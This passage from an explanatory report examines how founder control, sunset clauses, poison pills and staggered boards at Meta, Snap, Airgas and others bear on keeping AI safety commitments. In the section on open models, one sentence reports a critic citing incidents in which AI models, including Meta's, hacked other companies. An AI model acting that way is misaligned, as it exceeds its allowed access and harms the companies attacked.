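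The virtual reality spending has been harder to defend. NorthStar puts Reality Labs' losses at about $19 billion in 2025 and more than $80 billion since 2020, and calls Meta's retreat from virtual reality in March 2026 an abrupt reversal. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of the stock, so his share of an $80 billion loss is about $11 billion, and the other shareholders bear the remaining $69 billion. A founder could use the same freedom to keep paying for safety research in a bad year, but Zuckerberg used it to pursue a product he believed in and stopped when he changed his plans.

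### The commitment to open models

In July 2024, as Meta released its large language model Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg published an open letter saying that Meta was committed to open-source AI. Llama 3.1 had open weights, so anyone could download the numbers the model had learned in training and run or modify the model on their own computers. (Many programmers reserve "open source" for software released with everything needed to rebuild it, and Llama was released without some of it.) Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue.

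Zuckerberg argued in his letter that open models would be safer because more people could examine them for faults and no single company would control the technology. He also argued that large institutions could use the same models to defend themselves against criminals, since they would have more computing power than any individual criminal. He had told an interviewer that spring that Meta would stop releasing models if their capabilities made it irresponsible, although the letter made openness sound like a settled principle.

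A year later Zuckerberg put that qualification in writing. In his July 30, 2025 letter for Meta, *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised to share the benefits of AI widely, but warned of "novel safety concerns" and of the need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. It used the model in its own products and offered access only to selected partners, which made Muse Spark more closed than its rivals' paid models, as Fortune (2026) noted. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. In August, it released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and said developers would get access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta also planned to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark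 Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

Zuckerberg's essay accompanying the August release, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, expands on his 2024 argument. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. He applies the same reasoning to computer security, where widely available AI would help people find and repair weaknesses. In his view, limiting what individuals can use leads to centralized power without checks. He is less certain about biological weapons, where he recommends "additional humility" because there are few precedents.

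The main argument against openness is that nobody can undo it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can train the safeguards out of their own copies, and the developer cannot fix or recall those copies. Zuckerberg's reply works best for software, where defenders can patch millions of machines in a day, and is much weaker for biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

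Other critics doubt that distribution addresses the main danger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked why Meta thinks anyone could control a system far smarter than people. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies (Fortune, 2026). If developers cannot control their models, giving everyone a copy would multiply the problem.

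Closed models guard against misuse, so someone who worries most about misuse could welcome Meta's move away from open models. But Zuckerberg has argued that openness guards against concentrated power, and by that reasoning a closed Muse Spark concentrates power in Meta, and therefore in him.

Commercial motives explain the sequence at least as well as safety does. Meta had spent heavily on its new AI laboratory and now had a model worth charging for. When Meta partly returned to openness in August, Fortune (2026) suggested that the company might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Whatever the reason, Zuckerberg needed no shareholder vote for either change. The 2024 commitment was a policy that Meta's shareholders, outside developers and the public had no right to enforce.

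### *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may try to sue. In October 2022, James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to rule that Meta's directors had to consider the harm the company did to the rest of the economy. Frederick Alexander, who heads the advocacy group The Shareholder Commons, explained the suit in *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (2022).

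McRitchie started from the rule that directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders. He argued that sensible stockholders spread their money over many companies, so their returns depend on the whole economy. Suppose a fund owns 1% of Meta and 1% of every other company, and Meta makes a decision that adds $1 billion to its own value but reduces the value of the others by $3 billion. The fund gains $10 million on Meta and loses $30 million elsewhere. Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in Meta, gains about $135 million. McRitchie called this a conflict of interest and wanted the directors to prove that their decisions were fair.

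His examples came from internal documents that a whistleblower had leaked in 2021. They included research finding that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls, and a change to Facebook's algorithm that raised engagement but, according to internal memos, made the site "an angrier place".

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster assumed that these allegations were true and still dismissed the suit. He explained that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. The Delaware Supreme Court had based many decisions on this assumption, so he was not free to change it. Zuckerberg's large stake therefore created no conflict, because it gave him a reason to increase the firm's long-term value, as directors are supposed to do.

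Laster called the harm to outsiders McRitchie's strongest argument but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address it. A company that disliked strict rules in Delaware could incorporate in another state. Regulation is harder to escape, and Delaware supports it by forbidding directors to knowingly break the law for profit. He also cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that a diversified owner can profit when competing companies restrict output and raise prices. Investors who own shares in every AI developer might want them all to slow down for safety, but might also want them all to charge more.

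The ruling still allows a board to make voluntary safety commitments. Laster wrote that directors can and should consider harm to society when it affects the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not prosper. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that directors have no duty to protect diversified investors, but raises the concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on how far they may do so voluntarily.

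Laster also drafted sample charter clauses that founders could use to bind a company. One would limit the company's purpose to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, and a court could declare actions outside that purpose void. An AI company could presumably write a similar clause about dangerous models. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg could repeal such a clause as easily as he could adopt it.

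### Snap's shares without votes

Snap's *Prospectus* (2017) offered the public 200 million shares with no votes. According to IR Magazine, the company's Class A stock has no votes, Class B has one vote per share, and Class C has ten. Snap told investors that, to its knowledge, no company had previously listed on an American exchange by selling non-voting stock.

Snap's founders, Evan Spiegel and Robert Murphy, held all the Class C shares and had about 88.5% of the votes after its initial public offering in 2017. Spiegel wanted tight control because his earliest investor had imposed restrictions on later fundraising, according to Fortune (2017). Charles Elson, a professor of corporate governance, told Fortune (2017) that buyers would be "completely hostage to the actions of management" and that even index funds should refuse the stock. The price still rose 44% on the first day, though several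 index providers restricted such shares later that year.

A Snap founder keeps his votes even if he loses his job. *The Snap IPO*, a commentary by the law firm Farrell Fritz, noted that a founder could lose his job only if the two founders turned on each other. In 2017, neither founder alone had a majority of the votes, so the early investors and employees who held Class B shares could have decided a dispute between them.

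One founder's death would increase the other's voting power. The dead founder's Class C shares become Class B shares after nine months, dropping from ten votes each to one. Until then, under an agreement described by the law firm Weil, the surviving founder could control nearly all the votes. After the conversion, if the founders had each held half of their combined 88.5% of the votes, the survivor's share would be roughly 73%, up from 44% before the death, and public shareholders would still have no votes.

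The charter also converts a founder's Class C shares if he keeps less than 30% of the number he held at the offering. He can therefore sell up to 70% of them and keep ten votes on each of the rest. He can sell his Class A shares without losing any votes.

Control of Snap has become more concentrated since 2017. Class B shares turn into non-voting Class A shares when their holders sell them, so the early investors' votes gradually disappeared. Snap later told investors that the founders had more than 99% of the votes and that Spiegel alone had a majority. In 2022, Snap's board approved a plan to issue an extra Class A share for every share of any class if the stock price rose to $40 and stayed there. The founders could have sold those extra shares and kept their votes, but they agreed to convert some of their voting shares in certain circumstances.

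### A mission or a founder's preference

Neither company is at much risk of a hostile takeover. A bidder who bought every Meta share that Zuckerberg doesn't control would have 39.2% of the votes, and one who bought all of Snap's Class A shares would have none. The founders have also been willing to refuse large offers. Zuckerberg turned down about $1 billion from Yahoo in 2006, and Spiegel reportedly turned down $3 billion from Facebook in 2013.

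Shareholder pressure works only through the stock price. In 2022, it led Zuckerberg to cut jobs but not to change his main project. Snap is more exposed to this pressure than Meta because it has made a net loss in every full year since it listed and pays its staff largely in stock.

A founder's departure would not necessarily open either company to outsiders. Zuckerberg is 42 and Spiegel is 36. If Zuckerberg still controls Meta when he dies, control may pass to a successor he has chosen, who may care about different things. His share sales are not eroding his majority. Laster put his stake at 13.6%, and it is almost the same now because Meta's stock buybacks, including $44 billion in 2021, have largely offset his sales. If the Class B shares lost their majority, the charter would give Meta a staggered board, which would slow any attempt to replace the directors.

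Nothing at either company protects a commitment if the founders in control change their minds. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel, can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts but can only give advice about policy. Meta did not need the panel's consent to relax its content rules in January 2025, and the panel complained that the company had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

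These structures protect whatever the founder currently prefers. They would protect a mission well if the founder never wavered, but in five years Zuckerberg has renamed his company after the metaverse and then retreated from it. He has also promised open models, withheld his best one, and partly returned to openness. He cannot take back the Llama models that people downloaded in 2024, but he can reverse the rest of his commitment to openness.

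## Sunset clauses: when founder control should end

Zuckerberg's extra votes at Meta have no end date, so shareholders who dislike what he does with them can only wait or sell. A sunset clause ends such votes after a set time or event. Investors, law professors and regulators have argued for years about whether stock exchanges should require one, focusing mostly on what is good for shareholders. An AI company faces a harder choice, because a clause that ends the control of a founder who has dropped a safety commitment may also end the control of one who is keeping it.

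### Four kinds of clause

The simplest sunset clause ends founder control after a fixed term. Workday, which sells personnel and accounting software, listed in 2012 with a term of 20 years. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) points out that its two founders were 71 and 46 at the time, so they will be 91 and 66 when the term ends. Groupon chose five years and Fitbit chose twelve. Winden (2018) studied 139 companies with dual-class stock and found only two fixed terms from before 2010, but 32% of the companies that had listed since then had one.

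A dilution clause ends the extra votes when the founder's stake, or the whole super-voting class, falls below a set percentage of the company's stock. Winden found 48 companies with such clauses, and just over half of them set the trigger at 10%. Yelp, the review site, reached that trigger in September 2016, four years after it listed. With ten votes per share, super-voting holders lose their majority of the votes at 9.1% of the stock, so a 10% trigger ends their control only slightly sooner than dilution alone would. The trigger matters more when each share carries more votes. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, had 70 votes per share and could have kept control with less than 3% of the stock.

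Some charters end a founder's extra votes at death or departure. Snap's charter does so at death but not at departure. At Anthropic, the founders' controlling share disappears if the entity that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Without such a clause, control can outlast the founder's ability to use it. In 2019, Sumner Redstone was 95, in declining health, and still the controlling owner of the broadcaster CBS through his family's company, which his daughter effectively ran.

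A renewal vote lets the other shareholders decide whether the founder's control should continue. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a 10% dilution trigger, and its founder, Jeff Green, was approaching it. In December 2020, shareholders approved a package that replaced the trigger with an end date, as The Trade Desk (2020) announced. The company followed a Delaware procedure called MFW, after the case that established it. Under MFW, independent directors negotiate with the controller, and a majority of the other shareholders must also agree. A pension fund sued, and the Court of Chancery upheld the deal in 2022.

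The new end date was December 22, 2025. That August, the company asked shareholders to extend it by another ten years. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reported in *Double Trouble* that the company had combined this request with a waiver of jury trials in one resolution, so shareholders could not support one and reject the other. A fixed date may therefore not end a founder's control, because the founder can keep asking shareholders to extend it.

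### The case against perpetual control

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, two law professors, made the best-known argument for compulsory sunsets in a 2017 article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They argue that founder control gets worse over time and that the founder will not end it. This argument does not require founder control to be bad when a company lists.

One argument for sunset clauses is that a founder's advantage may not last. A founder may understand the business better than anyone when the company lists, but markets change, founders get older, and heirs may have no particular talent for the job. Spiegel was 26 when Snap listed and could control it for another half century. Sonnenfeld and Tian reply with examples such as Warren Buffett, whose super-voting shares at Berkshire Hathaway supported bets that took decades to pay off. His example shows that some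 controllers keep their edge for a very long time, but not that investors can identify them at the listing, when they must decide whether to accept a perpetual structure.

The next premise is that the founder's stake shrinks while the votes remain. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) argues that the costs of control escalate as the stake falls. Arithmetic supports this. A controller who owns half the stock gains from a decision only if the private benefit exceeds half the value the decision destroys, so each dollar of benefit can justify up to $2 of damage to the controller. At a 10% stake, a dollar of benefit can justify $10 of damage, and at 5% it can justify $20. Stakes that small are realistic. Pinterest's super-voting shares carry 20 votes each, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that two of its founders could hold half the votes with about 4.76% of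 the equity.

The last premise is that the controller has little reason to give up control even after it has become wasteful. Let *G* be the amount by which equal votes would raise the company's value, *f* the controller's share of the stock, and *B* what control is worth to the controller personally. The controller gives it up voluntarily only if

*fG* > *B*.

Control is wasteful whenever equal votes would add more to the company's value than control is worth to the controller. Wasteful control can still continue over a wide range of cases, because the controller receives only part of the added value. Suppose equal votes would add $10 billion, and the controller owns 10% of the company and values control at $2 billion. The controller would gain only $1 billion by giving up control, so they would keep it, and the other shareholders would miss out on $9 billion.

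In principle, those shareholders could pay the controller to leave. Magna, a Canadian maker of car parts, did this in 2010, giving its founder roughly $860 million in cash and shares for his super-voting stock. Pincus converted his super-voting shares at Zynga in 2018. These cases show that perpetual control can end, but only on the controller's terms. *Top IPO, Weak Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel 2026) repeats the argument about SpaceX, which has no sunset.

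### Vision, and the trouble with deadlines

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, by Goshen and Hamdani, argues that founders want control so they can carry out a strategy they believe will beat the market, and not mainly for private benefits. The paper calls the value a founder places on this strategy "idiosyncratic vision". Founders cannot prove to investors that the strategy will work, so control protects them if investors lose faith halfway. If it does work, all shareholders gain in proportion to their holdings.

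Their example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company, the Detroit Automobile Company, and wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors shut it down. Investors also controlled his second, the Henry Ford Company, and replaced him after the same quarrel. Ford insisted on control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and built it into one of the most successful businesses in history.

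Goshen and Hamdani concede that Ford's story doesn't prove founders right. The investors who removed him from his second company renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Later events also support the case for ending founder control. Ford's grandson took Ford Motor Company public in 1956 with unequal votes, and the family has kept control ever since, which Henry Ford's vision of car production can hardly justify.

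Still, if Goshen and Hamdani are right about why founders want control, a fixed term could put a founder back in Ford's position on a known date. Fisch and Solomon, who don't take a side on dual-class shares in general, argue that a fixed term is arbitrary because nobody knows at the listing how long a plan will take. Seven years is too long to wait if the founder's plan is bad, and may be too short for a company developing a cancer drug, which can take up to 15 years.

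A deadline, which the law professor John Coffee calls a "sharp cliff", also changes behavior before it arrives. A founder who will lose control next year has a reason to profit from it now, by steering opportunities to another business, taking excessive risks or selling the company in a deal that includes a good job for the founder.

Renewal votes were supposed to solve the problem of arbitrary dates, but Fisch and Solomon doubt that shareholders would vote on the merits, because voting no gives public shareholders valuable control. They also see no clear reason why shareholders would judge the founder's plan better later if they were too short-sighted to judge it at the listing. This second point seems too strong. After seven years, shareholders have seen how the founder treats them and whether earlier promises came true, so they know a good deal more than they did from the prospectus.

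Fisch and Solomon think clauses tied to events are more promising than those tied to a date, because a small stake, a transfer to heirs or a founder's departure is closer to the problem. They would leave companies free to choose. Brown (2025) reviewed the variants six years later, and the debate over which works best was still open.

### What the studies measure

Several researchers have tested the claim that unequal votes do more harm as a company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared the market valuations of dual-class and single-class companies in the years after listing. Fisch and Solomon report that the dual-class companies generally started with a higher valuation and lost that premium within about six to nine years. The gap between the controllers' votes and their equity grew significantly over the same period. Kim and Michaely put the turning point at eleven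 years. They found that profit margins and labor productivity fell more in aging dual-class companies than in single-class ones, and that innovation slowed faster.

These results fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's account, but they don't show when a sunset should take effect. An average decline by year nine could occur even if many companies should have ended founder control in year three and some should have kept it for 30 years. A premium that fades to zero also differs from a discount, and may only mean that investors no longer expect anything special from the founder.

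In a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, used data compiled at the SEC to compare dual-class companies whose charters had a sunset with those whose founders could keep control forever. The valuations of the two groups began to diverge two years after listing. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with perpetual control traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. Jackson called the analysis preliminary and used it to support a moral objection to "corporate royalty", meaning founders who pass control of public companies to their children.

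Jackson's comparison is closer to the policy question than a comparison with single-class companies, but the older companies with sunsets in his sample may have been unusual. They had been listed for at least seven years by early 2018, so they had listed by early 2011, and Winden found only two fixed terms from before 2010. Most of their sunsets were probably of other kinds, such as dilution clauses. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a compulsory seven-year term would raise valuations.

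Jay Ritter, a finance professor who keeps the fullest record of American listings, reports in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) that 37 of the 90 operating companies that went public in 2025, or 41%, had dual-class shares. The proportion was 7% in 2004, the year Google listed, and 10% over 1980 to 2025. He also calculated the returns for investors who bought at the end of the first day and held for three years, or until the shares stopped trading if that came sooner. For the most recent listings, he measured returns only to the end of 2025.

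| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average return | Relative to the market | Relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

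The "similar companies" are older listed companies of about the same size and ratio of book value to market value. Dual-class technology companies did very well compared with them, while unequal votes made almost no difference in other industries.

The technology figures compare companies from different eras. By Ritter's counts, 77% of the single-class technology companies went public in 2000 or earlier, many of them just before the dot-com crash, while half of the dual-class ones went public in 2015 or later. Adjusting for the market corrects for only part of that difference. Three years is also too short to test the case for sunsets, because the decline appeared at six years or more in the studies that found one.

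Averages can also hide the typical result, because a few enormous winners raise them. *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs*, from the index provider MSCI, uses medians instead and follows companies from listing to the end of 2025. The median single-class company trailed the American market by 16 percentage points a year, and the median company whose insiders had a larger share of the votes than of the equity trailed by even more. Each group had only 30 companies, so this is weak evidence against dual-class shares, but it is a good reason not to expect an investment in one such company to match Ritter's averages.

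A more basic problem with all of these comparisons is that share structures aren't assigned at random. CLS Blue Sky Blog links the rise of founder-controlled companies to venture capital, which now supplies so much private money that founders no longer have to give up control to public shareholders to raise funds. The founders with the most bargaining power are likely to be those whose companies investors most want to own. Such companies might have done well under any voting structure. Their early premium would then fade as they became ordinary, even if founder control had no effect. Similarly, founders who agree to a sunset may also treat shareholders well in other ways, which would produce Jackson's gap even if the sunset had no effect. A clean test would need a rule that imposed sunsets on some companies but not on similar ones.

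### The seven-year proposal

In October 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, asked the NYSE and Nasdaq to list new dual-class companies only if their charters ended unequal voting rights within seven years. Shareholders could extend the structure for up to seven more years at a time. Each extension would need a majority of each class, with one vote per share, so neither the founder nor the public could extend it alone.

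Six months later, Bernard Sharfman, a lawyer who writes on corporate governance, attacked the scholarship behind the idea. In *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019), he objected to the Council's use of Bebchuk and Kastiel's article as authority. He also wrote to Nasdaq, in a letter published by R Street as *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures*, that a compulsory term would be "extremely unwise". He worried that it would equalize votes while the founder's leadership was still adding value.

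Eight years later, neither exchange requires a sunset, and Nasdaq listed SpaceX without one in June 2026. If only one exchange required sunsets, it would risk losing listings to the other. Founders therefore still decide whether their control will end, subject to any concessions investors win at the listing.

### When the aim is safety

Goshen and Hamdani's defense of founder control doesn't extend easily to safety. The founder they describe expects to make more money than investors think possible and to share it with all shareholders. Their defense does not rely on benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride, fame or political power. A costly safety commitment fits neither category, because it may permanently reduce profits and mostly benefits people outside the company.

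Some safety commitments would pay for themselves. A company that tests its models carefully may avoid a disaster that would ruin it, and investors may undervalue this because they have never seen such a disaster. Here the founder does have a vision in Goshen and Hamdani's sense, but a renewal vote would be a poor way to judge it. Suppose the tests eliminate a 2% annual chance of disaster. A company that skipped them would still have an 87% chance of getting through seven years unharmed. After seven years without a disaster, shareholders could not tell whether the tests had worked or had been a waste of money.

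Other commitments would cost shareholders money even if everyone understood them perfectly. For example, a company might hold back a profitable model because it would harm strangers. Better information would make shareholders more certain of the loss. Ending the founder's control at a renewal vote would give them both more voting power and the profits from the model. Votes at Meta give some idea of how shareholders might choose. An estimated 85% of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control supported equal voting rights in 2026, but only 11% supported linking executives' pay to child safety.

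Under the Council's proposal, Google's founders would have lost their extra votes in August 2011 and Zuckerberg would have lost his in May 2019, unless shareholders had renewed them. Shareholders might well have renewed them, because both companies had been so successful. If they hadn't, Altimeter could have threatened a proxy contest at Meta in 2022 and perhaps stopped much of the spending on virtual reality, along with the order for AI chips. At Google, Pichai might have found it harder to turn down military work in 2018. Equal votes would have removed the founders' power to abandon the weapons pledge, but might also have prevented Google from making it.

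A fixed term gives up some protection against hostile bids and shareholder pressure, but it limits how long a founder who has changed their mind can stay in control. For an AI company, the term may end at the wrong time. If a company listed in 2026 with a seven-year term, a founder who dropped its safety tests in 2028 would stay in control until 2033. The "sharp cliff" at the end of the term could also be dangerous, because a founder who trusted nobody else to be careful might rush to finish a powerful system before losing control. The founder might instead use the remaining time to sign an agreement that binds the company's next owners, which would be the best outcome of a deadline.

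Dilution clauses look worse for safety than for shareholders. To retain control, the founder must keep a large stake, which gives them a reason to care about profit but also means they lose more by delaying a product. A founder who gave most of their shares to charity would have less to gain from cutting corners, but could lose control because of the gift. Clauses triggered by the founder's death or departure have fewer drawbacks. They don't affect a founder who still runs the company, and they stop control from passing to heirs who never committed to the mission, although the public shareholders who take over haven't committed to it either.

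Another option is to tie control to the founder's conduct. Berger, Fisch and Solomon (2023), in *Extending Dual Class Stock*, propose that a charter should state from the start when a company may extend its founder's votes. The conditions could include financial results, the development of a certain technology, or environmental and social standards. They mention an AI company that wants to build something new "without putting the power of that technology for sale to the highest bidder". (Berger's law firm represented Green in the Trade Desk negotiations, as the paper discloses.)

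An AI company could let its founders keep their extra votes only while an outside auditor confirmed that it was carrying out its safety tests. Founders who value control would then have a strong reason to keep testing. The charter would have to stop them from using their own votes to delete the condition, for instance by requiring the other shareholders to approve any change separately. Even then, those shareholders would gain control if the company failed an audit, so the ones who wanted faster releases might welcome a failure. The charter could remove that incentive by transferring the founders' extra votes to a body with a duty to the company's mission, rather than letting control pass to the other shareholders.

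## Poison pills and staggered boards: Airgas, Twitter and the bid for OpenAI

A company whose founders lose their extra votes, through a sunset clause or by selling shares, becomes open to hostile bids. Its directors can still resist with a poison pill and a staggered board. Each is a modest obstacle alone, but together they have stopped nearly every bidder who tried to overcome them. The directors control these defenses and can drop them.

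### How a pill dilutes a bidder

A board adopts a poison pill, formally a shareholder rights plan, by giving shareholders one "right" for each share they own. The rights have no effect until a buyer's stake crosses a trigger level, usually 10% or 15% of the stock. Every shareholder except the buyer can then use the rights to buy new stock at half price.

Twitter adopted a fairly standard pill in April 2022, with a 15% trigger and an exercise price of $210 (Associated Press, 2022). Each right would have let its holder buy stock worth twice that price.

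Suppose a company has the same pill and 100 million shares trading at $42. A bidder buys 15 million of them, which triggers the pill. The other shareholders hold 85 million rights, and each right buys ten new shares for $210. If they exercise all their rights, the company issues 850 million shares and collects $17.85 billion. The company is then worth about $22.05 billion, spread over 950 million shares.

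Few shareholders could raise that much cash at short notice, so the board can usually take the simpler option of swapping each right for one free share. The table shows both outcomes.

| | Before the trigger | Shareholders buy at half price | Board swaps rights for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 950 million | 185 million |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Value of each share | $42.00 | $23.21 | $22.70 |
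| Value of the bidder's stake | $630 million | $348 million | $341 million |

Either way, the bidder loses more than $280 million to the other shareholders and ends up further from control. Bidders therefore almost never cross the trigger. In the one well-known deliberate case, the software company Trilogy crossed a 4.99% trigger at Selectica, a smaller rival, in 2008. Selectica's board exchanged the rights for shares, which cut Trilogy's stake roughly in half.

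A board can adopt a pill in a day without asking shareholders, so a company without a pill is hardly more exposed than one with a pill. The board can also cancel a pill at any time for a token payment. A hostile bidder therefore usually makes its offer conditional on the board canceling the pill, and tries to replace the directors if they refuse.

### Why two elections are so much harder than one

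Replacing the directors can be quick if shareholders can remove them all at once. In June 1995, IBM offered $60 a share for the software company Lotus and began collecting shareholders' written consents to replace the whole board. Lotus agreed within a week to sell at $64 a share.

A staggered board stops a bidder from gaining control of the board in one election and cancelling the pill. If three of nine directors stand for election each year, a bidder who wins all three seats still has only a minority and has to win again at the next annual meeting. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, call a staggered board "effective" if shareholders cannot get around it by removing directors without cause or by adding seats and filling them.

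A staggered board delays a bidder by at least a year, but the authors argue that having to win two board elections is a separate problem. Shareholders are reluctant to elect a bidder's candidates without a firm price, so the bidder has to name a price before the first vote and keep the offer open until the second.

In their example, a company is worth $100 a share today and will be worth either $130 or $70 in a year. The bidder could run it better, so it is worth 20% more to the bidder in either case. If the bidder offers $110 and the company does well, shareholders will refuse to sell for less than $130. If it does badly, they will accept $110 for shares that are worth only $84 to the bidder. The bid therefore succeeds only when the bidder overpays, even though a sale would create value in both cases. With a single election a year from now, the bidder could wait to see how the company did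 before naming a price.

Companies often have other defenses. A supermajority rule may require two thirds of the votes or more to approve a merger with a large shareholder or to remove directors. Limits on special meetings and written consents force a bidder to wait for the annual meeting. Section 203 of Delaware's corporate law, which applies unless a company opts out, bars anyone who acquires 15% of the votes from merging with the company for three years. The main exceptions are for buyers who had the board's approval beforehand, who reached 85% in the transaction that took them past 15%, or who later get approval from the board and two thirds of the other votes.

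### The evidence from 92 hostile bids

Bebchuk and colleagues studied 92 hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. Forty-five of the targets had effective staggered boards, and no bidder gained control of any of them by winning elections or by coming so close that the board gave in just before a vote. They also estimated what would happen to an average target within nine months, after adjusting for other defenses and features of the bids.

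| Outcome | Without an effective staggered board | With one |
|---|---|---|
| The company stays independent | 34% | 61% |
| The first bidder buys it | 34% | 14% |
| Another buyer gets it | 32% | 25% |

Takeover lawyers had greatly underestimated this effect. When asked how much an effective staggered board would improve a target's chance of staying independent, they answered five percentage points on average.

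The protection weakened with time. Thirty months after the bid, 21 of the 45 best-defended companies were still independent, compared with 11 of the 47 others. More than half of the 45 had been sold, mostly to someone other than the first bidder.

Shareholders gained 18% on average over nine months if the company stayed independent and 55% if it was sold. The study estimated that effective staggered boards reduced returns for shareholders of hostile-bid targets by 8% to 10%, and found no significant increase in the price when a company was sold. The gap between 18% and 55% probably overstates the cost of staying independent, because companies that fought off a bid may have differed from those that sold in ways the study could not measure.

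Gordon, in *Takeover Defenses Work. Is That Such a Bad Thing?*, mocked the idea that the findings should shock anyone. The question in his title is a fair one for an AI company, because most of the people a safety commitment protects are not shareholders. A defense that costs shareholders 10% could be worth having if it kept dangerous models away from a careless buyer. But the study measured whether companies stayed independent, and an independent company can still drop its commitments.

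### When a board may resist

Between June 1985 and March 1986, the Delaware Supreme Court decided three cases that still govern takeover defenses.

In *Unocal*, an oil company was resisting a bidder who offered cash for just enough shares to take control and risky bonds for the rest. Shareholders had reason to sell quickly even if they thought the price too low, because anyone who waited would get the bonds. The court let the board fight back, but because directors might resist a bid to keep their own positions, they must show that they investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company. Their response must also be proportionate. Under later rulings, directors may not force a deal of their own on shareholders or make it realistically impossible for a bidder to win control of the board. Any other defense must fall within a range of reasonable responses.

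In *Moran*, the court upheld a pill that Household International's board had adopted before any bid appeared. It warned that the board could not arbitrarily refuse to cancel the pill and would have to pass the *Unocal* test when an offer came. The court was reassured that a bidder could still replace the directors, all of whom stood for election every year.

Under *Revlon*, directors who choose to sell control of the company for cash or break it up must seek the best price reasonably available. A hostile bid alone does not create this duty. A few years later, the court ruled in *Paramount v. Time* that directors need not give up a considered long-term plan for a quick profit.

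Under the three rules, the board of a company with a mission has wide freedom to protect the company's plans, including its safety work, as long as it refuses to sell. Once it agrees to a cash sale, it would struggle to justify taking a lower price from a buyer who promised to continue that work.

### Airgas: sixteen months of refusal

The hardest test of these rules began in October 2009, when Air Products privately offered $60 a share for Airgas, which sold bottled gases to factories and hospitals. Airgas refused, and in February 2010 Air Products made a fully financed cash offer directly to its shareholders. Airgas had a pill with a 15% trigger, a staggered board, a supermajority rule for some mergers and the protection of Section 203.

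Air Products raised its price to $63.50 in July and $65.50 in September. At Airgas's annual meeting that month, Air Products' candidates won all three open seats, unseating Peter McCausland, Airgas's founder and chief executive. The board then added a tenth seat and gave it to him. Shareholders had also voted to hold the next annual meeting in January 2011, which would have brought the next board election forward by about eight months. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down that change because annual meetings of a company with a staggered board must be about a year apart.

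The three directors Air Products had nominated then questioned Airgas's managers, asked for a third investment bank's opinion and concluded that Airgas was worth more than the offer. In December, Air Products made a "best and final" offer of $70 a share. All ten directors rejected it, and one of the Air Products nominees told the others, "We have to protect the pill." The board thought Airgas would be worth at least $78 a share in a sale.

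Air Products and some Airgas shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to order the board to cancel the pill. William Chandler, who headed the court before Strine, refused in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc.* (Chandler, 2011). He accepted that holders of a majority of Airgas's shares might well sell to Air Products at $70, because much of the stock belonged to short-term investors who had bought it after the bid to profit from a sale. Under the Supreme Court's precedents, the danger that shareholders would sell for too little counted as a threat, and the board could use the pill against it.

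Chandler clearly disliked this conclusion. He wrote that shareholders had all the information they needed and that he personally thought the pill had served its purpose. But the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled in the Selectica case that a pill and a staggered board together did not unlawfully block a takeover, since a bidder could still win a second election, though no bidder was known to have done so. Airgas's charter also let holders of 67% of all shares remove the whole board at a special meeting. To reach that threshold, Air Products would have needed about 85% of the independent shares likely to vote, and Chandler was not persuaded that it could get them.

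Airgas's law firm, whose co-founder Martin Lipton invented the pill, welcomed the decision as "historic" in The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Court Reaffirms the Poison Pill and Directors' Power to Block Inadequate Offers* (2011). Chandler insisted that his ruling did not allow boards to "just say never". But in practice, a board in Airgas's position can refuse a bid as long as it keeps winning elections and can show good reasons for thinking the price is too low.

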